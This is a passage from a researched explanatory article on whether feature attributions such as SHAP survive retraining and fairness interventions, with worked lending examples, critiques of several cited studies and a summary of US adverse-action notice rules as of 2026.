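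Next, the researchers trained versions of another language model, BERT, with a penalty on the attributions of racial words, and repeated the check. Occlusion still detected biased predictions, as did all the methods based on gradient size except integrated gradients. That method, which adds up gradients between a neutral input and the real one, became less reliable when the penalty also used gradients. Attributions based on attention, the weights a language model uses to combine information from different words, became much less reliable, especially when the penalty also used attention.

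An auditor should therefore avoid checking a model with the kind of attribution its developers used to train it, unless tests show that the method still works. Removing an identity word is similar to replacing it, which makes the success of occlusion less surprising.

These tests show which of a model's predictions are biased, but judging an intervention requires comparing models. Wang and colleagues tested that separately, using seven versions of BERT and four methods of prompting Qwen3-4B. They ranked the BERT versions and the prompting methods by average attribution to identity words, then compared these rankings with rankings by bias on new data. No attribution method consistently did as well as measuring bias on a validation set, which ranked the Qwen3-4B prompting methods perfectly. The researchers suggest that debiasing changes how a model's attributions behave, which makes attributions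 hard to compare across models.

These results concern how individual predictions change when identity words do. For gaps between groups, neither the attributions nor the gaps measured on the validation set predicted the ranking on new data better than chance. So even measuring the gap directly may not be enough if the sample is too small or the gap varies a lot between samples.

### Auditing a single model for proxies

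Auditors sometimes use a feature ranking to decide whether a model relies on a proxy. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads argue that such an audit can be no better than a coin toss. Their result applies when the proxy and a legitimate feature are strongly correlated and have similar average importance across retrained models. If the audit flags the proxy whenever it ranks above the legitimate feature, audits of two separately trained models will disagree about half the time.

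The condition of similar importance is essential, but the researchers define it too loosely. Their definition would include a pair whose average gap in importance equals the standard deviation of that gap across training runs. By their formula, 84% of models would rank such a pair in the same order. That share would be close to half only if the average gap were close to zero.

Their lending example has the same problem. They suggest that zip code (a proxy for race) has a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.8 with income bracket, so retraining could move zip code from third place to eighth. But their own credit experiment measured how often the main reason for refusing a loan changed between models, and no reasons changed when the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.9, 28% of reasons changed, and at 0.3, 20% did, so a weaker correlation doesn't guarantee a more stable audit.

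Caraker and colleagues also conclude that the audit's result depends on the random seed rather than on the model's reliance on the protected attribute. This confuses the training process with the trained model. If one model relies more on zip code and another more on income, audits of the two models can disagree and both be right. An audit of the lender's March model can correctly describe how that model uses neighbourhood, but the lender can't assume the next retrained model will use it the same way.

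## What can be reported that survives a change of model?

A complete feature ranking seldom survives a change of model, but weaker statements can. A lender may be able to say that income and neighbourhood both lowered an applicant's score, even if it can't say which lowered it more. To say anything more specific, it has to explain its current model, and do so again after every change.

### Compare the shift with ordinary retraining

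A fresh explanation in March describes the March model, but it doesn't show whether fairness or mere retraining caused the differences from January. To separate the two, the lender can compare several fairer models with several ordinary ones:

1. Fix the test cases, background data, output scale and SHAP estimator for all models.
2. Train, say, 20 ordinary models and 20 fairer ones, using the same 20 random seeds for both. If future retraining will use new data, also draw a new training sample for each seed.
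3. Discard models that predict too badly to use, by the same rule in both groups.
4. Explain one model from each group several times, to measure estimation error.
5. Compute every model's global importances, and the rank correlation and top-k overlap for every pair of models.
6. Average these figures separately for ordinary pairs, fairer pairs and mixed pairs.

A low correlation in a mixed pair, one ordinary model and one fairer one, may only mean that fairer models vary more. Suppose the average correlation is 0.95 between two ordinary models and 0.80 between two fairer ones. Even if the intervention did not change any feature's typical importance, a mixed pair would have a correlation of roughly √(0.95 × 0.80), or 0.87. Only a figure clearly below 0.87 would suggest that the typical ranking had changed.

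Forty models make 780 pairs, but each model appears in 39 of them, so a standard significance test would overstate the evidence. The lender can instead measure the distance between the two groups' average importances, then repeat the measurement thousands of times, randomly swapping the labels "ordinary" and "fairer" within each seed. If the swapped labels rarely give a distance as large as the original, the intervention probably changed the attributions.

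Comparing averages over many models is much more reliable than comparing a single model before and after it is made fairer. Suppose neighbourhood's importance averages 0.40 in ordinary models and 0.30 in fairer ones, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. The difference between one model of each kind has a standard deviation of 0.07, so a fall of 0.10 could easily be chance. With 20 models of each kind, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of only 0.016.

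Exponentiated gradient reduction needs one more control, because it also replaces a single model with a mixture. The lender can run the method with a fairness limit so loose that the ordinary model already meets it. Any difference between that run and the strict one comes from the constraint.

The main drawback is having to train 40 models instead of two. This is easy for a small random forest but may require too much compute for a large neural network.

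### Average over many models

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when good models order the features differently, so Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. The analyst trains many models, averages each feature's global importance across them, and reports a tie when two features are too close to separate.

Averaging M models divides the standard deviation of the gap between two features by √M. Let Δ again be the average gap and σ its standard deviation across models. For the average to show the true order 95% of the time, the analyst needs about 2.71 × σ²/Δ² models:

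| Δ/σ | Single models with the less common order | Models to average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 11 |
| 0.15 | 44% | 121 |
| 0 | 50% | No number is enough |

On one set of simulated data, the researchers report a flip rate below 1% with 25 models, although in their chart they describe the 1% as variation in the importances, which is a different quantity. In a second simulation, averaging 25 models cut the flip rate from 16–19% to 3–4%. A rival method that does not rank features with overlapping confidence intervals had flip rates of 0.2–3.1%, but it ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs.

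Stable rankings were harder to get on real data. For worst perimeter and worst area in the breast cancer data, the flip rate was 45% for both single models and averages of ten, and 30% for averages of 25. It fell to zero for averages of 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so every such average was identical. By their formula, about 14% of averages of 50 newly trained models would still show the less common order. The two importances were 0.940 and 0.901, so reporting a tie would be more useful than reporting an order.

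The proposed test for ties divides the average gap by its standard error, σ/√M, and declares a tie if the result is below 1.96. Caraker and colleagues treat a pair that reaches 1.96 as reversing in about 2.5% of models or fewer. This is a mistake, because the test result grows with the number of models while the disagreement between individual models stays the same. With 25 models, a pair that just reaches 1.96 has a gap of 0.39σ, and about 35% of single models would order it the other way. Passing the test supports the order of the averages, but the gap must be at least 1.64σ to expect the same order from 95% of individual models.

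Some datasets don't need a large ensemble. The researchers suggest starting with five models and adding more only for doubtful pairs. In a survey of 37 datasets, they estimate that this would take about 12 models on average.

A more basic objection is that an average may describe no model that the lender uses. If one model relies only on income and another only on neighbourhood, averaging their importances credits both features, but the model that refused the applicant used only one. The lender could solve this by deploying the average of the models' scores. As with the mixture of models discussed earlier, the signed SHAP values for that combined score are the averages of the members' values, but the analyst must recompute its global importances. The lender would also have to remeasure fairness, since a threshold on the combined score can produce new gaps in approval.

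### Report only what all good models agree on

An average can also hide the fact that a good model ranks the features differently. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five neural networks on simulated data in which two features played identical roles. For one case, four of the networks ranked the second feature higher, so the average did too. The fifth network did not, although it was the second most accurate of the five.

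Their alternative is to report a statement only if it holds for every model in the Rashomon set. For each case, they check three things in turn: whether the prediction is on the same side of the average in every model, whether each attribution always has the same sign, and whether the same one of two attributions is always larger. The result is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of features and leaves others unranked.

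The lender's earlier example shows how this works. Scores of the form wa + (1 − w)b had an error within 5% of the best whenever w was between 0.25 and 0.75. For two applicants, the attributions in those models are:

| Applicant | Income | Neighbourhood | What all the models support |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = −1, b = −1 | −0.25 to −0.75 | −0.25 to −0.75 | Both features lowered the score |
| a = −1.5, b = −0.4 | −0.375 to −1.125 | −0.10 to −0.30 | Both lowered it, and income lowered it more |

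If the lender moves from w = 0.5 to w = 0.75 for fairness, both statements in the last column remain true. They would not be guaranteed to hold if the fairer model's error fell outside the 5% tolerance. To make a statement that still holds after an intervention, the lender has to choose a set of models wide enough to include the one it will adopt.

Laberge and colleagues calculate how far a feature's attribution can vary across all the good models without examining each one. For linear regression, the good models form an ellipsoid in the space of weights, and a formula gives the highest and lowest attribution inside it. For random forests, they train 1,000 trees and consider every forest made from at least m of them. The lowest possible attribution for a feature is the average of its m lowest values among the trees.

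On census income data, allowing an error rate about three percentage points above the best gave m = 798. The method kept 54% of the statements that a single model would have supported. But any two forests that each contain at least 798 of the same 1,000 trees share at least 596, so this is a narrow set of models. A forest that a lender retrained with fairness weights would contain different trees, so the agreement might not extend to it.

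All the forests gave one woman a low chance of having a high income, although she did have one. Every forest gave her sex an attribution close to zero. Laberge and colleagues suggest that a company she sued could cite this in its defence. The defence would be weak against a claim about unequal outcomes, because the forests could still use proxies for sex.

They also built models that imitate COMPAS risk scores and compared a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences to a 54-year-old white man with three. The best-fitting model predicted scores of 4.9 and 2.5 out of 10 and attributed part of the difference to race. When they included models with up to 2% more loss, some gave race a negative attribution, but all still gave age the largest positive one, so only the statement about age survived. This doesn't show that COMPAS ignores race, because the imitations used seven features and the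 real system uses 137 factors.

Laberge and colleagues defend unanimity partly because majority opinions can be circular: most models might put income above debt ratio, most might put debt ratio above neighbourhood, and most might put neighbourhood above income. Unanimity can seem too strict, though, since one model in a thousand can rule out a statement. A more practical difficulty is that the tolerance has no agreed value, and if it is too wide, the models agree on almost nothing. The method also covers only linear and additive regression, kernel ridge regression (a smooth non-linear method) and random forests, so it can't yet be used for neural networks.

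An importance distribution keeps more information than a partial order. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) resamples the data many times, finds all the good models for each sample, and computes a feature's importance in each model. It then calculates the share of good models in which the importance exceeds any given level, weighting each sample equally.

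Resampling matters because the Rashomon set, the set of good models, can change greatly from one sample to another. When Donnelly and colleagues resampled a dataset of 124 cases 500 times, the number of good models ranged from ten to over 10,000. In one sample, a feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good models, so some didn't rely on it, while in another it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so all of them did.

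In four simulations, the method and four simpler ones all separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones, but the method was better at measuring how important the features were. Its intervals, each computed from one dataset, contained the true importance in 95% of checks on new datasets. For each of the other methods, the intervals almost never contained the true importance of at least one feature. When the researchers drew 50 new datasets from each noisy simulation, the typical overlap between two of the method's intervals was 0.69, compared with less than 0.55 for methods that used the Rashomon set without resampling.

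The method requires heavy computation and suits only a few kinds of model, namely sparse decision trees, linear models and their close relatives. The simulations involved over 10.8 million trees. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends the method for research in genetics and criminal justice, where the aim is to learn which features carry information about an outcome in the world. A lender has a different question to answer when it explains why it refused a particular applicant.

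### Control the attributions during the intervention

A lender can also choose an intervention that limits how the attributions change. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) proposes a method meant to remove the protected attribute's influence while keeping the influence of every other feature. Dropping race and retraining doesn't do this, because it can increase the influence of a proxy such as zip code.

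One of their methods trains a model with race as an input and then averages its predictions over the possible values of race, whatever the applicant's own. Applied to the score from the previous section that used race directly, it gives:

| Version | Weight on income | Weight on neighbourhood | Gap in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with race | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Race dropped, neighbourhood takes over | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
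| Race averaged out | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.50 |

In this additive score, the SHAP values of income and neighbourhood stay the same. The remaining gap of 0.50 comes from real use of those two features, which Grabowicz and colleagues consider acceptable if the features serve a legitimate business purpose. Someone who regards the weight on neighbourhood as unfair will disagree. The method also would not change a model that never used race. In Grabowicz and colleagues' experiments, the method kept accuracy relatively high and reduced several measures of disparity. But the lender has to train the full model with race as an input, which, according to Franks and Miroshnikov, American credit law prohibits.

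Franks and Miroshnikov instead keep the trained model f and subtract a weighted sum of correction functions:

new score = f(x) − θ₀ − θ₁w₁(x) − … − θₘwₘ(x)

The functions w stay fixed, and an optimiser chooses the weights θ to balance accuracy against the difference between the groups' scores. The model does not use race to score an applicant. As with the earlier single correction, the analyst can explain f and each w once, then combine those explanations arithmetically to explain any version of the model. Suppose the score is 0.6a + 0.4b and neighbourhood is the only correction function. For the applicant with a = b = −1, raising θ₁ from 0 to 0.3 changes neighbourhood's attribution linearly from −0.4 to −0.1, while income's stays at −0.6.

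The lender could therefore show in advance how each degree of fairness would change an applicant's explanation. It could also protect a feature's attribution by leaving that feature out of the corrections. Neither the preview nor the protection holds if the lender retrains f.

A third approach makes stable explanations one of the training goals. Popoola and Sheppard's *GESD* uses a genetic algorithm to tune a neural network for predictive performance, demographic parity and similar explanation stability in two groups. It slightly changes each person's data, averages the SHAP and LIME explanations, and records how much the result changes. Explanations that pass this test could still change when the model does. The measure also captures only the gap between the groups, so a model whose explanations were equally unstable in both would get a perfect score. On that measure, logistic regression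 with plain reweighing did as well as the new method on one of four datasets and better on the other three.

Choosing among finished models may be simpler. *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space* (Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues, 2025) clusters fairness-tuned models by feature importance, so that a decision-maker can see which features each option relies on. It first stretches the space of importances so that models with similar accuracy and fairness lie close together. This could hide the differences that matter most here, which are between equally good models that use different features. A lender that wants continuity could instead pick, from all the models that meet its accuracy and fairness targets, the one whose attributions are closest to the old model's.

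### Use a model that people can read

An additive model computes one contribution per feature and adds them up, so the analyst can read each contribution directly. Laberge and colleagues show that two attribution methods, marginal SHAP and expected gradients, give identical answers for such a model. This does not hold for conditional SHAP when features are correlated. With marginal SHAP, an additive model has a faithful explanation with no estimation error.

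An additive model doesn't give a unique explanation of the data, because other additive models may predict just as well. Laberge and colleagues fitted additive models to the prices of 1,446 houses, after dropping one feature from each strongly correlated pair. In the best model, the lack of a garage lowered the predicted price of the cheapest house. Among other models with nearly the same error, it raised the prediction in some and lowered it in others. Even when each model is read correctly, the explanation depends on which one the analyst chose.

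Using a readable model therefore ensures that the explanation is faithful, but not that it will survive a change of model. It does make any change in the explanation easier to see. If a lender retrains an additive model for fairness, it can compare the old and new income curves directly, without wondering whether the explanation method caused the difference.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The choice of model matters most to applicants when the lender must explain a refusal. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five income features (salary, bonus, overtime, commission and equity) that had a correlation of 0.7, and three uncorrelated features. They trained 25 XGBoost models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the researchers consulted. The most common switch, between salary and bonus, affected 10.8%. The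 top two reasons varied between models for 71.8%.

The 43.2% figure includes every person for whom any of the 25 models disagreed on the main reason, so two models picked at random would disagree about fewer people. The figure also depends on the set-up. In the same researchers' other credit experiment, the main reason did not change at a correlation of 0.7. They report that averaging all 25 models made the main reason 100% stable. But a single average can only give one answer, so a fair test would compare it with the average of 25 new models.

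American law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but not a complete ranking of them. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, from the consumer finance regulator CFPB, creditors must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and these must accurately describe the factors actually scored. The regulation sets no number, but the interpretation says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that lenders can't just say the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. They don't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose any credit score it used and, according to a Federal Reserve summary, generally up to four key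 factors that lowered that score.

These duties remained in late 2026, although the rules on fairness had changed. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes a rule, in force since July 21, that removes disparate impact from Regulation B. Many fairness interventions try to reduce disparate impact, which is unequal effect on groups without unequal treatment. The rule's other two main changes concern special-purpose credit programmes and the discouragement of applicants, not notices of refusal. Lenders still have some legal reason to reduce disparate impact. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) warns that private plaintiffs may still attempt disparate-impact claims under the credit statute itself, and KPMG (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act and state laws are unchanged.

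Lenders must describe the factors actually scored, which favours explaining the model that made the decision. Caraker and colleagues call their averaged ranking a defensible explanation for regulators, but a factor could rank high in it even if the deployed model barely used it. An explanation from before a fairness intervention has the same weakness. Averaging is easier to defend if the lender also uses the averaged score to make its decisions.

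The lender can still make its notices less arbitrary. If salary and bonus are nearly tied, it can list both, since the rule allows several principal reasons. It could also add up the signed attributions of the five income features and give "income" as one reason, so that the stated reason would no longer switch between salary and bonus. Whether "income" is specific enough would depend on the case, and an applicant with a good salary and no bonus would learn less from it.

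The model's documentation should disclose the instability. Caraker and colleagues suggest naming each group of correlated features, giving its total importance and estimated flip rate, and telling readers to treat its members as interchangeable. They argue that the EU AI Act requires this disclosure, because Article 13 covers "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may create risks, and they count unstable attributions among these. This is their interpretation, not a regulator's ruling. A warning in the documentation also wouldn't tell a refused applicant which factors had counted against her, which matters for the Act's separate right to an explanation of individual decisions.
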